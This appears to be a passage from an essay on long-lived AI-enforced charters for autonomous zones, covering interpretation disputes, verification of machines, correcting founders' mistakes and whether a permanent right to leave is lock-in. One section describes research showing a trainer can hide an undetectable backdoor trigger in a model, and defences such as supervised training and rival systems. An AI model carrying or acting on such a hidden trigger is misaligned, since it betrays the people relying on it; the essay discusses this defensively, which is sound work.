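Even perfect copies of the original rules would leave room for dispute. Suppose a charter lets the authority enter a zone only to prevent "imminent mass death". A century later, the zone opens a laboratory using a technique nobody had imagined when the charter was written. The institution could ask an original copy of the AI what the founders would have thought, but someone would first have to explain the technique to it, and whoever did so could influence the answer. It would be fairer to let the zone and the authority each put their case,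 as they would to a court, and to publish the whole exchange.

### How people could check the machines

To believe a promise of exit and autonomy, residents of a zone would need to know that the machines outside their border contained the rules they had agreed to. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Each zone could keep the fingerprint of the approved system and compare it with the fingerprint of the software running on the machines, if the authority let the zone's inspectors reach the hardware and the inspectors could trust their own instruments.

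This would show that nobody had altered the approved system, but the system might have been faulty or treacherous from the start. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a secret trigger in it that no feasible amount of testing will find. In some simple kinds of model, even someone who could examine all the inner workings would not find it. A machine could therefore pass extensive testing and still open the gates when it received the trigger.

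One response is to have inspectors from the zones watch the training from beginning to end. Another is to have several rival teams build separate systems, all of which must approve an order before the army enters a zone. A saboteur would then have to corrupt every system. Sometimes a faulty system would block a justified order, but for people mainly afraid of invasion, that is better than letting an unjustified order through.

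Inspectors would also have to verify that the authority had no other forces, which could be the hardest part. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. To rule out a secret army of that kind, the zones would need to search the authority's territory about as thoroughly as it might want to search theirs. If the authority refused, the zones would have good reason to doubt its promises, but by then they might be unable to do anything about it.

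### Correcting mistakes

Copying protects a rule from accidental damage. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%, and the institution can usually restore a single corrupted copy from the other two. But if the founders made a mistake, all three copies will contain it, and more reliable copying will make it last longer.

Founders are likely to make mistakes because they cannot foresee everything a charter will have to deal with. Suppose a charter required every community to admit a fixed share of the people who needed a new home. That rule might be sensible for humans, but AI systems could later gain legal rights as persons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that giving every copy of an AI a vote would hand power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Giving every copy a right of entry could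 overwhelm small communities just as quickly.

A procedure for correcting such mistakes could also be used to break the promise. The authority will call the change it wants a correction, and may sincerely believe that it is one. Requiring both the authority and the affected zone to consent would make abuse harder, because neither could release the authority from its promise alone. It would also address MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern that a binding agreement might persist after both parties had come to regret it. Holding two votes several years apart would give residents time to recover from a panic or expose a bribe.

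Joint consent would not help people oppressed by the zone's own leaders, since those leaders could veto any change that weakened them. The charter would therefore need to treat an individual's right to leave separately from the zone's right to govern itself, so that Ruth could get an unfair exit rule corrected without her elders' permission.

### Is a permanent right to leave a form of lock-in?

A rule that machines enforced for a million years would be a form of lock-in regardless of its content. People who would object to a permanent state religion but accept a permanent right to leave should at least explain why the two are different.

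Thomas Jefferson objected to permanent constitutions. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from life expectancy tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. Madison replied that regular expiry would cause constant uncertainty and conflict. He thought later generations could give tacit consent to a constitution by not changing it.

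Madison's answer works only if people can change their constitution. If machines would stop any amendment, the lack of amendments would not show approval. The residence theory has the same weakness when nobody can emigrate. Making the right to exit permanent would therefore protect people's choice to leave by taking away their choice to amend that right.

A permanent right to leave would probably bind later generations less than most permanent values would. If everyone came to prefer living in one community under one religion, they could do so, and the right would go unused. If the founders had instead made the religion permanent, people who stopped believing in it would have no lawful way to live differently.

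The right would still burden people who never used it, including Ruth's neighbours and the city that admitted her. Parents who believed a child had a duty to stay with her people could reasonably say that the founders had made a liberal idea of the good life permanent. They would be partly right, but they could still practise and teach their way of life, whereas a permanent ban on leaving would give their daughter no alternative to it.

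The case for making a right permanent is weaker when the right belongs to a zone rather than an individual. Suppose later generations came to believe that a zone's treatment of its animals was monstrous. The common authority could still ban the practice if individuals had a permanent right to leave, but not if the zone had a permanent right to govern itself, and the animals could not emigrate. If a zone of 3,000 people also had permanent borders while the population elsewhere grew tenfold, people born outside it would have good reason to ask why their ancestors had given away so much land.

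A political order could make a few individual rights almost impossible to remove, such as the right to leave a community and have somewhere to go. Autonomous zones could instead hold their powers and land for long fixed terms, with an independent review before each renewal. Those powers and land could not be changed during a term without the zone's consent. Zones would be less secure than under a permanent charter, because an authority that meant to abolish them might wait for the term to end. The reviewers would therefore have to be people the authority could not appoint or dismiss by itself.

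Founders might also be wrong about individual exit, perhaps because one person could carry some danger across a border. They could allow temporary limits, as human rights law does for public health. But a ruler could keep renewing those limits, and machines that enforced them as faithfully as the right itself could hold people in place for a very long time.
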